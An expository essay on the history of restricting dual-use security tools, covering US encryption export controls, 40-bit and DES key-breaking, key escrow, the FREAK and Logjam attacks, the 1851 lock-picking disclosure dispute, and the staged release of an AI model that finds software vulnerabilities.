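# Restricting tools that serve both attack and defence: the precedents of encryption exports and vulnerability disclosure

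## Tools that protect and attack by the same means

A dual-use tool has both legitimate and harmful uses, or both civilian and military ones. Since the Second World War, governments have tried to restrict such tools by licensing exports, demanding weaker versions, keeping copies of keys and limiting publication. Software makers and security researchers have developed their own customs for deciding when to reveal a flaw. More recently, AI companies have adopted several of these methods for models that can find flaws in software. In the hardest cases, which include ciphers, software flaws and network scanners, the same capability serves both uses, so nobody can remove the harmful one and keep the useful one.

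### A cipher, a software flaw and a network scanner

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A cipher is the method of scrambling, and the key is, in the simplest arrangement, a secret number that sender and receiver share. An eavesdropper without the key has to find a weakness in the cipher or try keys one after another, and each bit added to the key doubles the number of keys to try. The same cipher that stops a thief from reading a bank's transfer can, without any change, stop the police from reading a spy's report. A cipher does not itself attack anyone, so the harm lies in whom it protects. An intelligence service that relies on interception will see that harm more clearly than a bank does.

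A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break its security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being secure. The flaw was in the code for TCP, the protocol computers use to confirm which pieces of data have arrived. When a message confirmed a range of data, OpenBSD checked the end of the range but not the start. A sender could cause an arithmetic overflow by putting the start about two billion positions away from where it belonged. Together with a second mistake later in the code, this made the system try to write to an invalid memory address and crash. The same description can help a programmer find the missing check and an attacker work out what to send.

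An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to attack, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. Exploits also help defenders. The AI model that found the OpenBSD flaw attaches a working demonstration to its bug reports, which lets maintainers confirm that the problem is real. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker has not yet patched, usually because it does not know of the flaw. Even after the maker issues a patch, a machine stays open to attack until its owner installs it.

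A network scanner sends short messages to the addresses on a network and lists the machines that reply, the services they offer and often their software versions. A company's security staff use this list to find forgotten servers with outdated software, and an intruder can get the same list by running the same scan. A related tool, the fuzzer, feeds a program millions of random inputs and detects crashes. Carlini and colleagues recall that when fuzzers first came into wide use, some people feared they would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster, which they did. Fuzzers have since become a standard part of defence, and projects such as OSS-Fuzz run them on important open-source software.

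### The difference from ordinary dual-use

Most dual-use goods are easier to classify as civilian or military. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) gives the example of the Boeing 707, which airlines flew throughout the 1960s and 1970s while Western air forces flew its derivatives as cargo planes, tankers and intelligence platforms. The US government knew that a foreign buyer might put a civilian aircraft to military use, but it allowed the exports as a business necessity. It judged such goods by the customer and by how the maker had configured them, which an inspector can check by looking, for example, for refuelling gear.

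Officials at first tried to sort ciphers in a similar way, by strength, as one might sort guns by calibre and leave small arms to civilians and artillery to armies. But a cipher good enough for a billion-dollar transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message, and it runs on ordinary office equipment much the same for a banker as for a general. Ciphers have no feature like refuelling gear that marks them as military, and weakening them affects both users equally.

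Military and civilian uses of encryption can sometimes be told apart. Some cipher equipment is plainly military because of what surrounds the cipher, such as the devices that identify aircraft to military radar. American rules of the 1990s also made allowances for products that used strong encryption only for banking transactions, or that used cryptography only to check a user's identity. So regulators could sometimes separate the uses when the cipher was sealed inside a product with one narrow job. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study that Congress had requested, shows how easily this went wrong. Kerberos was a program for checking identities, but a small part of its code could also encrypt users' traffic. To avoid falling under the export rules, most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all its cryptography, including the part that checked identities,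 because both functions used the same cipher.

Attack and defence are even harder to separate in AI models that write code. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not train its model Claude Mythos Preview specifically to attack software. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them.

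### The lock controversy of 1851

The quarrel over whether to publish this kind of knowledge is older than computers. In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition, an international show of industry, as the representative of the American lock makers Day & Newell. According to a newspaper notice of that year, reprinted in the magazine Cabinet (2006), people had considered the British locks made by Bramah and Chubb "quite as impregnable as Gibraltar". On 22 July, before eleven witnesses, Hobbs opened a Chubb lock on a strong-room door in Westminster in 25 minutes and locked it again in seven. He then worked on a padlock that the Bramah firm had displayed for decades in its Piccadilly window, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. He opened it after 51 hours of work over 16 days. The arbitrators awarded him the money, and the firm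 paid under protest, complaining that nobody had watched him work.

Two years later Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, told the public how to pick a lock like Chubb's. In such a lock a row of levers blocks the bolt, and the right key lifts each lever to exactly the height at which the bolt can pass. The picker hangs a weight on an instrument in the keyhole so that the instrument pushes steadily on the bolt. The levers never line up perfectly, so the bolt presses harder on one of them than on the rest. The picker feels for the lever that sticks and raises it until it comes free. The bolt then moves slightly and presses on another lever, and the picker repeats the process until the last lever comes free and the bolt slides back.

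Chubb could learn from the same explanation. The firm cut teeth and notches into the moving parts so that steady pressure on the bolt would jam them. According to the treatise, however, a skilled operator could still learn enough from the pressure to make a false key.

*The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015) recounts that *The Times* worried that a taste for lock-picking would spread to the wrong people, and that some journalists deliberately left out the method. Hobbs and Dodd disagreed. "Rogues are very keen in their profession", they wrote, arguing that thieves already knew more than any book could teach them and that silence kept only honest owners ignorant. They compared the fuss to an earlier one over the adulteration of London milk, when the milkmen had already known the tricks and exposure only taught customers to be more careful. They also argued that open discussion would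 push inventors to do better. Hobbs sold locks himself and stood to gain from doubts about his rivals' products.

The weak point in this argument is the claim that the burglars already knew. Churchill describes Hobbs's technique as apparently new to British locksmiths, who for decades had thought only other methods were practical. A writer in *Fraser's Magazine* objected that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the technique nearly twenty years earlier, but added that, fortunately, very few people had noticed. A published method can remain obscure until a famous contest draws attention to it.

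Publication nevertheless seems to have done little harm, though not for the reason Hobbs and Dodd gave. The safe-maker George Price enquired in the 1850s and found no case of a thief picking a good modern lock. A decade later he went through 36 recent safe-breakings and found two where the thieves had picked the lock. Thieves had easier ways in. The gang that stole the South-Eastern Railway's bullion in 1855 got past Chubb locks by copying the original keys. The burglars who robbed a jeweller in Cornhill in 1865 ignored the lock and hammered metal wedges into the safe's frame.

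The benefit is harder to establish. Applications for lock patents rose in the 1850s, but a new patent law of 1852 had also encouraged them. Churchill suspects that the contests kept makers busy with locks when they should have been strengthening safes.

Even the treatise withholds one method of attack. A footnote to its description of a lock by Edmund Beckett Denison mentions that a thief who got at the lock while it was open might be able to make a false key, by a method that it was "not advisable to publish". Denison had a remedy, which he offered to explain privately to anyone who wished to manufacture the lock.

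### Where a restriction can act

Denison chose whom to tell. Restrictions can also limit who receives a tool, how strong it is, and what people may publish about it and when.

Export licensing controls who receives a tool. An export licence is a government's permission to send goods, software or technical information to a foreign country or person. In the early 1990s, the US Commerce Department licensed dual-use goods, mostly under broad rules about types of product and countries of destination. It had to consider foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere. The State Department licensed munitions, which then included most strong encryption, and it generally wanted to know the specific product and customer. It could refuse a sale even if the customer would then buy from another country.

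A munitions licence also restricted what the customer could do with the product after the sale. The exporter had to write the permitted uses into the contract, and the conditions typically barred the customer from re-exporting the product or passing it to anyone else. The National Research Council found that enforcing these conditions abroad was slow and uncertain, though the government did enforce them.

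A rule that limits a tool's strength applies to every customer. From 1992, for example, American companies could export certain encryption products much more easily if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. Limits on publication restrict knowledge instead of products, as when a newspaper omits a lock-picker's method. These limits can be temporary. A researcher who intends to publish everything about a vulnerability may withhold the details until a patch exists or a deadline passes, and may tell the software's maker, or the users most at risk, before anyone else.

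Developers can combine these choices. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers instead of releasing it generally. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of those. They promised to report each flaw to the maintainers first and to publish the details within 135 days of the report. They also published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld documents, so that readers could later check that Anthropic had held them at the time.

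### Prevention, delay and a shift in who holds the tool

Whether a restriction works depends on what it is meant to achieve. In *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) say policymakers should settle that before anything else. The most demanding aim is prevention, which means keeping the tool from ever reaching the people the restriction targets.

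Access to software is hard to restrict. As the National Research Council pointed out, a disk with a cipher on it looks like any other disk. Anyone with a single copy abroad can make any number of perfect copies almost for free. Gallagher and colleagues think that attempts to deny access to a technology that consists almost entirely of software are likely to fail. Even for technology for weapons of mass destruction, which includes a good deal of physical equipment, they report that controls in the decades after the Cold War "slowed but rarely stopped" determined buyers and spurred some countries to develop the technology themselves.

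Export controls on encryption seem to have been meant to delay the spread of strong cryptography, a more modest aim than preventing it. The National Research Council concluded, partly from talks with senior officials, that the controls existed to slow that spread and to let the government see what companies were developing. Intelligence officials accepted that in the long run they would be able to read less. The policy failed to prevent the spread but delayed it rather well, and Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, credit it with forty successful years out of fifty.

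Nobody can observe how fast a tool would have spread without the restriction, so any estimate of delay is partly a guess. The National Research Council thought that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. But few people used encryption inside the United States either, and the Council could not say how much of the slow uptake was due to the controls and how much to indifference to security. The value of a delay also depends on what people do with the time. An intelligence service can keep reading messages for more years. Software defenders can patch vulnerabilities, which Anthropic hoped they would do when it gave them its model before others had anything similar.

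A restriction can also change who holds the tool without much changing how many people do. This helps if defenders get the tool first, but does harm if law-abiding users lose it while determined attackers find another source. A count of refused licences might make even the harmful outcome look like success. The major powers designed their own ciphers, which American export controls could not restrict. The National Research Council expected large corporations and rich governments to be able to build encryption they could not buy, but thought small companies and poor governments much less likely to do so. An American intelligence agency may still have gained if it wanted to read some of those poorer governments' communications, but a small foreign company with trade secrets to protect was worse off.

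## Licensing the export of encryption, 1945 to 2000

The American system for licensing encryption exports took shape after the Second World War, when the United States accounted for a little more than half of the world's economy. As Diffie and Landau describe it, the government still had the machinery of wartime economic control, and refusing exports cost American companies little because they had few foreign customers. Nearly all buyers of encryption were governments and armed forces, so officials classed all of it as munitions, including voice scramblers too weak for serious military use. Most products that could keep a message secret stayed in that class until 1996, long after banks and computer companies had begun to need them.

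### How a company got a licence

The State Department kept the Munitions List, the list of military goods that needed a licence to export. For encryption, it relied mainly on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. So the agency that would have to break an exported cipher had a large say in whether a company could export it.

A company usually talked to the NSA before applying for an export licence. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that the two sides used these talks to negotiate how the product had to change. The company then sent the State Department a formal application naming the product and the customer, and usually had an answer within a few weeks. When officials described the system as fast, they were counting only those weeks, while companies also counted the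 talks. One American firm wanted a licence only to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts called this a formality, but the firm was still waiting more than a year later.

The need to name the customer was itself a problem for the many manufacturers that sold through distributors. A distributor might not know the final buyer, or might not want to reveal a client to its supplier. From 1983 the State Department eased the problem by issuing distribution licences, which let a foreign distributor sell to many users and made the distributor responsible for checking them.

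The Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods were much easier to live with. The National Research Council's comparison of the two systems in the mid-1990s includes these differences:

| | State Department (munitions) | Commerce Department (dual-use) |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high risk of diversion to a barred country |
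| Equivalent foreign products | Officials could consider them | Officials had to consider them |
| Court review of a refusal | No | Yes |
| Regular review of the list | No | Yes |

A company could ask the State Department to transfer control of a product to the Commerce Department, a procedure known as commodity jurisdiction. If the State Department agreed, the company could sell the product abroad after a single government review, without seeking approval for each customer. By 1990 all products that only checked identities or detected tampering could take this route, and mass-market software that kept messages secret could do so case by case. From 1992 software with 40-bit keys qualified almost automatically. But the State Department generally released only a program's object code, the version that a computer runs and that is hard to alter. It kept the source code, which programmers write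 and can easily change, on the Munitions List.

The two laws treated foreign availability differently because they had different purposes. Under the dual-use rules, the government weighed military risk against lost trade, and it gained nothing by blocking a sale that a foreign competitor would make anyway. Arms sales were also an instrument of foreign policy, and a government may refuse to arm a country it disapproves of even if someone else will. Encryption was on the Munitions List, so the same reasoning applied to it. The National Research Council heard of an American bank that wanted to send encryption to its own branch in China. The State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record. The delay may have worked as a protest, but it did not keep the encryption out of China, because a Swiss firm got the contract.

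Under the Commerce rules, "export" also included releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States, according to *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* (Denning and Baugh, 1999). An American company could therefore need a licence to let a foreign employee work on its encryption. A representative of a large bank told the National Research Council that an American citizen who worked on the bank's software in England could bring that software under American controls.

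### COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement

A country acting alone can restrict only its own exporters, so the United States tried to get its allies to adopt similar rules. From 1949 they coordinated through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls, whose members included Japan and most of western Europe. Its main purpose was to keep militarily useful goods from countries outside the group. Members could sell one another many things they would not sell to outsiders, but Diffie and Landau note that even these sales often required burdensome approval.

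COCOM made little sense after the Cold War, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it. This looser group of 33 countries included Russia and other former members of the Warsaw Pact. Its members agree on a common list of goods to control, but each country decides for itself which exports to license.

Until December 1998 the Wassenaar list covered encryption of any strength, but a clause called the General Software Note allowed members to let their companies export mass-market software with keys of any length. American negotiators wanted to end this exception. Under the deal they won, members removed controls on all products with keys of up to 56 bits and on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, but ended the exception for stronger mass-market software. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), from the Commerce Department's licensing office, presents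 this as both a simplification and the closing of a loophole. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil-liberties groups, warned that it might reverse some of the recent liberalisation. Both descriptions are fair, since the deal freed weak products and tightened the rules on strong ones. The deal still depended on each government to apply it, and some had never restricted encryption exports before.

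### Weaker encryption inside the United States

No American law limited the encryption that people could buy or use in the United States, but the export rules weakened the encryption available there anyway. Diffie and Landau give three reasons. First, the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. Second, security works properly only if engineers design it into a product from the start, so a company could not easily add strong encryption later for American customers. Third, selling two versions was expensive, especially when users of one had to exchange files with users of the other, and it made clear to foreign customers that theirs was the weaker version.

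The National Research Council found that companies spent much more on marketing, manufacturing and supporting a second version than on writing the extra code. Netscape did sell a boxed copy of its web browser that could use 128-bit keys, but the free download had only export-strength encryption because people abroad could download it too. Far more Americans used the download because it was so much more convenient. Microsoft planned to ship its Windows NT 4 operating system everywhere with 40-bit encryption. American users could replace it with something stronger, but the Council expected that many would not bother.

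The NSA and the State Department even claimed control over products that contained no encryption but had an interface through which users could add their own. One large software company sold its main product as a set of parts that customers assembled themselves. It found no sensible way to sell an exportable version, so its American customers got much weaker encryption than they would otherwise have had.

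Diffie and Landau believe that by the 1990s the government valued the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for the foreign one. The FBI told the Council that the controls had quite possibly reduced American sales of encryption products and slowed their spread. This is good evidence that officials knew of the effect, but weaker evidence that they intended it. Companies would have found it worthwhile to sell a separate version with stronger encryption if enough Americans had been willing to pay for it, but most customers were not asking for one.

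American businesses abroad had less protection too. A multinational company told the Council that intruders had broken into a support office in China and apparently copied computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the site belonged to a Chinese company, and the export rules had made it hard to install encryption there.

### Foreign products and lost sales

Companies argued that foreign suppliers would take the business they had to refuse. Their favourite evidence was a survey by Trusted Information Systems, an American computer-security company, which began counting encryption products worldwide in 1993. By December 1997 it had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) raised the count to 805 products from 35 countries. At least 167 of these products used ciphers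 stronger than the 56-bit American standard. The researchers came from George Washington University and the research division of Network Associates, a security-software company. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, provided part of their funding.

One can accept the count and still question what it proves. The National Research Council examined the earlier survey and learned that Trusted Information Systems had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth of the products and had only brochures for the rest. The Council read some of the brochures and manuals and found bad designs, including a British product that accepted a single-character key. However, it had no reason to think that comparable American products were better, and Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be about equal in quality.

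A more serious difficulty is that most of these products did nothing except encrypt. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA published their own study, which found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Both agencies had an interest in that finding. It is still compatible with the industry's count, because a determined buyer could get a separate encryption program from many countries, while an ordinary office worker used whatever came with an American word processor or browser.

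This began to change as business moved online. Hoffman and colleagues quote a 1998 report by an advisory committee to the Commerce Department on Brokat, a German company that had barely existed four years earlier. Brokat got into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in the Netscape and Microsoft browsers, and then won half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so its American competitors had lost much more than encryption sales. Other foreign companies suggested on their websites that American products came with red tape and weak ciphers.

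The best-known estimates of lost sales came from trade groups, and they are very far apart:

- The Software Publishers Association cited a survey by the National Computer Security Association that put known losses in 1993 at $160 million.
- The Business Software Alliance said in 1993 that $6 billion to $9 billion of American companies' revenue was at risk.
- The Computer Systems Policy Project projected that $3 billion to $6 billion in sales of encryption products would be exposed in 2000, along with $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of the computer systems that went with them.

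"Known losses" differ from revenue "at risk", and lost sales are hard to define. If a customer rejects a $10,000 system because its encryption is weak, the seller loses $10,000, though the encryption may have accounted for very little of the price. If a customer expects licensing trouble and never invites an American company to bid, nobody records a loss. National security officials thought the industry's figures were much too high. The Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, but it was willing to defend a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year, which it expected to grow.

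### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

In a study published in the summer of 1996, the National Research Council concluded that the wider use of encryption would do more good than harm and was inevitable in the long run. Opponents of the controls had expected the study to support official policy, because many of its sixteen experts had worked for the government and thirteen received security clearances. The Council recommended relaxing the export controls step by step without abolishing them. It said companies should be able to export products easily if these used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's own 56-bit cipher from 1977. It argued that keeping some controls on stronger products would "buy time" for the security agencies to adjust.

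In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's control to Commerce's. His memorandum, printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996), cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the importance of the market to the American economy. But the executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), removed much of the benefit to companies. When licensing encryption, Commerce did not have to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, as it did for other dual-use goods. The Justice Department got a vote on the boards that reviewed applications. Clinton also directed that encryption return to the Munitions List if Congress passed a new export law too weak to maintain "adequate controls". State Department officials moved to Commerce to do the same work, and many people expected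 little to change.

Clinton said he set aside foreign availability because officials could not discuss it in public or in court without revealing classified information. He did not say what the information was. Presumably, to argue that a foreign product was not a real equivalent, the government might have had to admit that the NSA could break it.

The government then let companies export 56-bit products quite freely during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop systems with key recovery, a form of key escrow in which the authorities could obtain a copy of the key. In September 1998 Vice President Gore announced that from 31 December companies could export 56-bit products without any such promise. They could also sell products with keys of 128 bits or more to banks, health organisations and online merchants in 46 countries, and send them to their own foreign subsidiaries. Diffie and Landau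 call this "too little, too late". Customers had come to expect 128-bit keys, which seemed to cost no more than shorter ones.

On 16 September 1999 the government announced that it would largely stop using key length to decide what companies could export. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) set out the detailed rules on 14 January 2000. A company now submitted a product for one technical review and could ship it after thirty days unless the government asked for more time or information. If the product was "retail", meaning roughly that it was widely sold and customers could not easily change its encryption, the company could sell it to anyone outside the embargoed countries, including foreign governments. Other finished products could go to any private customer outside those countries, but sales to governments needed a licence.

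Five months later the European Union went further and ended encryption export controls among its members and several close trading partners. The United States followed in July. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* of October 2000, American companies could export to any customer, including governments, in the EU and eight other countries as soon as they had submitted the product for review.

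Many encryption exports remained under control. USIA (2000), the US government's information service, listed seven countries to which companies could not sell encryption: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Companies also needed licences to sell non-retail products to the governments of countries outside the favoured group of allies, and the retail category excluded high-end routers and other equipment for large networks. Officials considered exports of commercial source code to those countries case by case. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), tools for breaking encryption needed a licence even for export to allies.

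Diffie and Landau think this was a clever compromise. American intelligence was mainly interested in other countries' national communication systems, and the government kept control of the equipment for those systems. It stopped sorting ciphers by strength and went back to judging the customer and the product, much as it had always done with civilian aircraft.

### Why the government gave way

The internet did most to make the old policy untenable. It made software much easier to send across borders. It also turned encryption from a specialist product into something every large software company had to offer, because people who shopped or banked online needed it. The industry's complaints about foreign competition would have been less persuasive if encryption had still been a product for banks and governments.

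Open-source software, whose source code anyone can read and change, also weakened the controls. It was written by programmers scattered around the world, while the licensing system was designed for finished products made by identifiable companies that could answer for them. If an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers with the source code could easily add it. The government also faced a court challenge to its control of published code, and the new rules helped it avoid a final ruling.

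Pressure from Congress seems to explain the timing. In 1999 the SAFE bill, which would have freed encryption exports, passed all five House committees that had to consider it and was on its way to a vote of the full House when the government announced its own change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, neither this bill nor a Senate bill that had also passed its committee went any further. By acting first, the government kept the power to tighten the rules again without asking Congress. Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

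The security agencies had become less united as well. In public, officials had defended the controls by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, because they did not want to discuss spying on friendly countries. According to Diffie and Landau, this pushed policy towards what the police needed, such as access to a particular suspect's messages under a court order. The intelligence agencies wanted to collect foreign communications broadly and in secret, and lost enthusiasm for proposals that did not help with this.

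The armed forces, meanwhile, wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and they needed it to be secure. They could not expect software companies to build strong encryption into their standard products while export rules gave them a reason to leave it out. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre helped present the new policy in September 1999. "We are just as vulnerable in Cyberspace as anyone," he said, according to the trade news site CIOL. The Pentagon's interest was real, although an official defending a decision already made would probably say something like this anyway.

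The case for ECHELON as a cause is more speculative. ECHELON was an electronic spying network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. A report for the European Parliament in April 1999 described how it intercepted commercial communications, and many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying for their own companies. The US government denied giving companies secret intelligence. Diffie and Landau argue that the affair turned European governments against the American position only months after the Wassenaar deal. That would help to explain the European decision of June 2000, which the United States then had to match. But their argument rests largely on the order of events, and European governments also had software companies that wanted to export.

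### Did the controls fail?

In *Doomed to Repeat History?*, written for the Open Technology Institute, which campaigns for digital rights, Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) give the usual verdict that the controls were a mistake that harmed business and privacy while foreign encryption was readily available. Their disagreement with Diffie and Landau, who count forty of the fifty years as successful, is partly about the goal. Kehl and colleagues themselves describe the government's aim as delaying the spread of strong encryption, and the controls could have achieved that even though they eventually collapsed.

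Crediting the controls with forty years of success is probably too generous, because for roughly the first thirty hardly any private customers wanted encryption, so there was little demand to restrain. The harder test began in the late 1970s, after the government had published DES and academic researchers had invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a key.

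The controls seem to have passed that test for a decade or more. The United States accounted for more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. By keeping strong encryption out of American products, the government kept it from most of the people who would have used it without thinking about it. There were many foreign encryption programs, but most people never installed one.

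The best objection to blaming export controls for the low use of encryption abroad is that use was also low inside the United States, which may mean that people everywhere were indifferent to security. But the United States is a poor comparison because the export rules had also weakened the products sold there, which may have caused some of American users' apparent indifference.

The government's own evidence is of little help. In 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration said the controls could be very effective because only a few countries, generally friendly ones, could make sophisticated encryption. A year later it acknowledged that the number was growing but reached the same conclusion. The survey by Hoffman and colleagues had already found encryption products from Russia and Iran.

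The licence figures are also a poor measure of what the controls stopped. Officials refused only 20 of the 1,749 encryption applications they processed in the 1999 fiscal year, and 9 of 1,094 the year after. But companies had told the National Research Council that they did not apply when officials had warned them informally that an application would fail, and no one counted the products that companies weakened or never made.

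The controls probably delayed the spread of built-in encryption by some years and stopped working well in the mid-1990s, when online business gave customers a reason to look for other suppliers. The delay harmed people whose messages and files were left unprotected, but there is no good estimate of how much.

The security agencies did not try very hard to restore the controls. A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new restrictions on encryption. According to Diffie and Landau, neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he soon dropped the idea. They think investigators of terrorism were by then learning more from who was contacting whom, and from where, than from the content of the messages.

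## Weakened ciphers and escrowed keys

In the 1990s the US government tried two ways to let the public use encryption while keeping its own ability to read encrypted messages. It limited the length of keys so that an agency with enough computers could find them by trial and error. It also promoted key escrow, which allowed strong ciphers but kept a copy of the keys for the authorities.

### The 40-bit compromise

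Diffie and Landau trace the 40-bit limit to a deal that the NSA and the Commerce Department struck in 1992 with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software. The deal covered only two RSA ciphers, both trade secrets, so customers had to take their quality on trust.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could try them all in a month or so. The government's DES cipher had 56-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the search would take 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long, and the same computer would need about 5,500 years. A 128-bit key is 88 bits longer than a 40-bit one, so the search would take 2⁸⁸ times as long, or some 26 trillion trillion years.

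These figures assume that the cipher has no flaw that gives the attacker a shortcut. They also assume a single computer that never gets faster, which is much less realistic. A group with 65,536 such computers could search all the 56-bit keys in a month. Each doubling of computer speed also offsets one bit of key length. If speed doubles every 18 months, it offsets the difference between 40 and 56 bits in 24 years, and between 40 and 128 bits in 132 years.

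The compromise probably satisfied neither side. A month of protection is too little for a company's product plans, let alone its personnel records. But even 40-bit encryption could have hindered the NSA if many people had used it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to pick out the messages worth recording, and encryption makes this harder. When hardly anyone encrypts, the agency can record every encrypted message, on the theory that its sender has something to hide. Diffie and Landau think that weak encryption on even a few percent of the world's communications would have been a formidable obstacle.

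### Breaking keys in public

The 40-bit limit made sense as a compromise only if the NSA could break the keys and a customer's competitors could not. In July 1995 Hal Finney, a programmer, tested this by posting a recorded session between Netscape's browser and a server, encrypted in the export mode, and challenging others to read it. A month later Damien Doligez, a French researcher, announced the key. In *SSL challenge -- broken*, Doligez (1995) reported searching on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three French institutions. He found the key in eight days, after trying a little more than half of the possibilities, but another group had found it about two hours earlier.

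Doligez used 960 workstation-days, not counting the parallel computers, so one workstation would have needed five years or more to try every key. Diffie and Landau's estimate of a month on a 1992 personal computer therefore seems too short, at least for the cipher as Netscape used it. The ratios between search times for different key lengths are the same whichever estimate is right.

Netscape replied that decrypting one session would cost at least $10,000 in computing time. That December, Integrated Computing Engines announced that a student, Andrew Twyman, had decrypted one on one of its machines for $584. The machine itself cost $83,000, according to a magazine report that Netscape employee Weinstein (1995) discussed on a mailing list.

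DES took a little longer to break. RSA Laboratories ran a series of public contests to break it, and the early winners were volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, counted up to 22,000 volunteers and more than 50,000 processors. The volunteers' best time was 39 days. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. EFF complained that the government had long pressed industry to use DES or something weaker without revealing how easy DES was to crack.

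The machine tried about 92 billion keys a second, according to Rambus, a chip company. At that rate, trying every 56-bit key would have taken nine days, but the group was somewhat lucky and found the right one after trying about a quarter of them. The machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds, but would have needed more than 100 billion billion years to try every 128-bit key. Most of the budget went on research and design, so a second machine would have been much cheaper. In January 1999 the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers together found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, as EFF (1999) reported.

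In September 1998, two months after the 56-hour search, the government announced that it would lift restrictions on exports of 56-bit products. By then a civil-liberties group could break 56-bit keys, as the NSA had presumably been able to do for years. Because computing keeps getting cheaper, a limit on key length gives a government special access only until others can afford the same search.

### Export-grade options in web protocols

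The weak ciphers were still causing trouble long after people had stopped choosing them. Netscape designed SSL, the protocol that first encrypted web traffic, in the mid-1990s. SSL and the early versions of its successor, TLS, had to serve both Americans with strong encryption and foreigners with export-grade encryption, so their designers included options for both. At the start of a connection, the browser sends a list of the options it supports and the server picks one. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, but the export options stayed in the software. The usual advice to server operators was to support every cipher so that old browsers would still work.

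In one export mode of SSL version 2, the browser created a 128-bit key and then sent 88 bits of it unencrypted, which left 40 bits secret.

In 2015 and 2016 researchers announced three attacks that exploited the leftover options. Two of them, FREAK and Logjam, required an attacker who could intercept and change the traffic between a browser and a server. The attacker altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption, and the server replied with a weak key. The browser and server then checked that their records of the opening messages matched. But the check relied on the key they had just agreed on, so an attacker who broke that key in time could forge the check.

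The weak keys in FREAK and Logjam were 512-bit public keys. Public keys have to be much longer than keys for ordinary ciphers because an attacker breaks them by solving a mathematical problem instead of trying every possibility. Diffie and Landau equate a 64-bit key for an ordinary cipher with a public key of roughly 650 bits.

FREAK, which researchers announced in March 2015, attacked RSA, a public-key system that an attacker can break by finding the prime factors of a large number. The attack also required a browser bug, which made Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome accept a short key they had not requested. David Adrian, who helped to discover the other two attacks, put the cost of factoring a server's export key at $100. His paper *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* also reports that 18% of 1.2 million visits to a test page came from vulnerable browsers,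 though the visitors were not a random sample. Some of the vulnerable visits came from Firefox, which did not have the bug, and antivirus software that intercepted the connections was probably the cause.

Logjam, announced that May, exploited a flaw in TLS itself rather than a bug in the browser. It attacked Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which two computers agree on a secret over an open line by doing calculations with a shared prime number. The server signed the prime but not the choice of cipher, so the browser could not detect that the server was using an export option. Most of the work of breaking such an exchange depends only on the prime. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, spent a week on the calculations for each of two primes, and could then break a connection in about 70 seconds. 82% of the vulnerable sites used one of those primes, which came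 with the popular Apache server software.

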